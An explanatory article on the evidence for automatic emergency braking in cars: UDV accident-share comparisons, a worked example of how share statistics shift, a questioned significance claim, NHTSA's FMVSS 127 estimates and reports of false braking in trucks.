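UDV compared serious accidents from 2011 to 2022, each with injuries and costs of at least €15,000. Accidents prevented by automatic emergency braking (AEB) don't appear in an accident database, so the study compared the share of each accident type with and without AEB. Collisions with a vehicle moving or waiting ahead made up a quarter of the accidents between cars without AEB, but only 12.5% of those between cars that all had it.

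Of 100 accidents, for example, 25 might be collisions with the vehicle ahead and 10 might involve pedestrians. If AEB prevents only 14 of the 25, 86 accidents remain. The share of collisions with the vehicle ahead falls to 13%, while the share involving pedestrians rises from 10% to 12%, even though their number hasn't changed. UDV also found a higher share of pedestrian accidents among cars with AEB, but this doesn't show that the system makes them more frequent. The cars with AEB were also newer and more often had other assistance systems, so the change in shares can't all be attributed to AEB.

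For pedestrians and cyclists, UDV had 346 cases without AEB and 12 with it. The car and the other person were moving at right angles in 114 of the 346 cases (33%), but in one of the 12. UDV calls this difference statistically significant, but its reported p-value is 0.066, above the usual limit of 0.05. Collisions while the car was turning made up a larger share of the cases with AEB, at 7 of the 12, compared with 28% of those without it. A reasonable explanation is that Euro NCAP began testing pedestrian AEB in turns only in 2020, the average year in which the AEB cars in the data were first registered, but 12 cases are too few to confirm it.

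FMVSS 127 should add to these benefits if it takes effect. NHTSA has estimated that each year it would save at least 360 lives, prevent at least 24,000 injuries and cost $354 million, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. These forecasts depend on cars doing as well on the road as on the test track.

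More sensitive braking also carries risks. In comments reported by Land Line, truck drivers described systems that braked for the shadow of a bridge or for a guardrail on a bend. NHTSA has investigated 18 complaints about false braking in Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane. FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false activation, so a manufacturer can't pass by making the car brake for everything.

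An average benefit can also hide a group that the system does not protect at all. If AEB prevented 27.3% of crashes with ordinarily dressed pedestrians and none with the 1% who wear reflective workwear, the overall figure would still be 27%. A crash study of that kind could not distinguish this from a system that protected road workers as well as everyone else.
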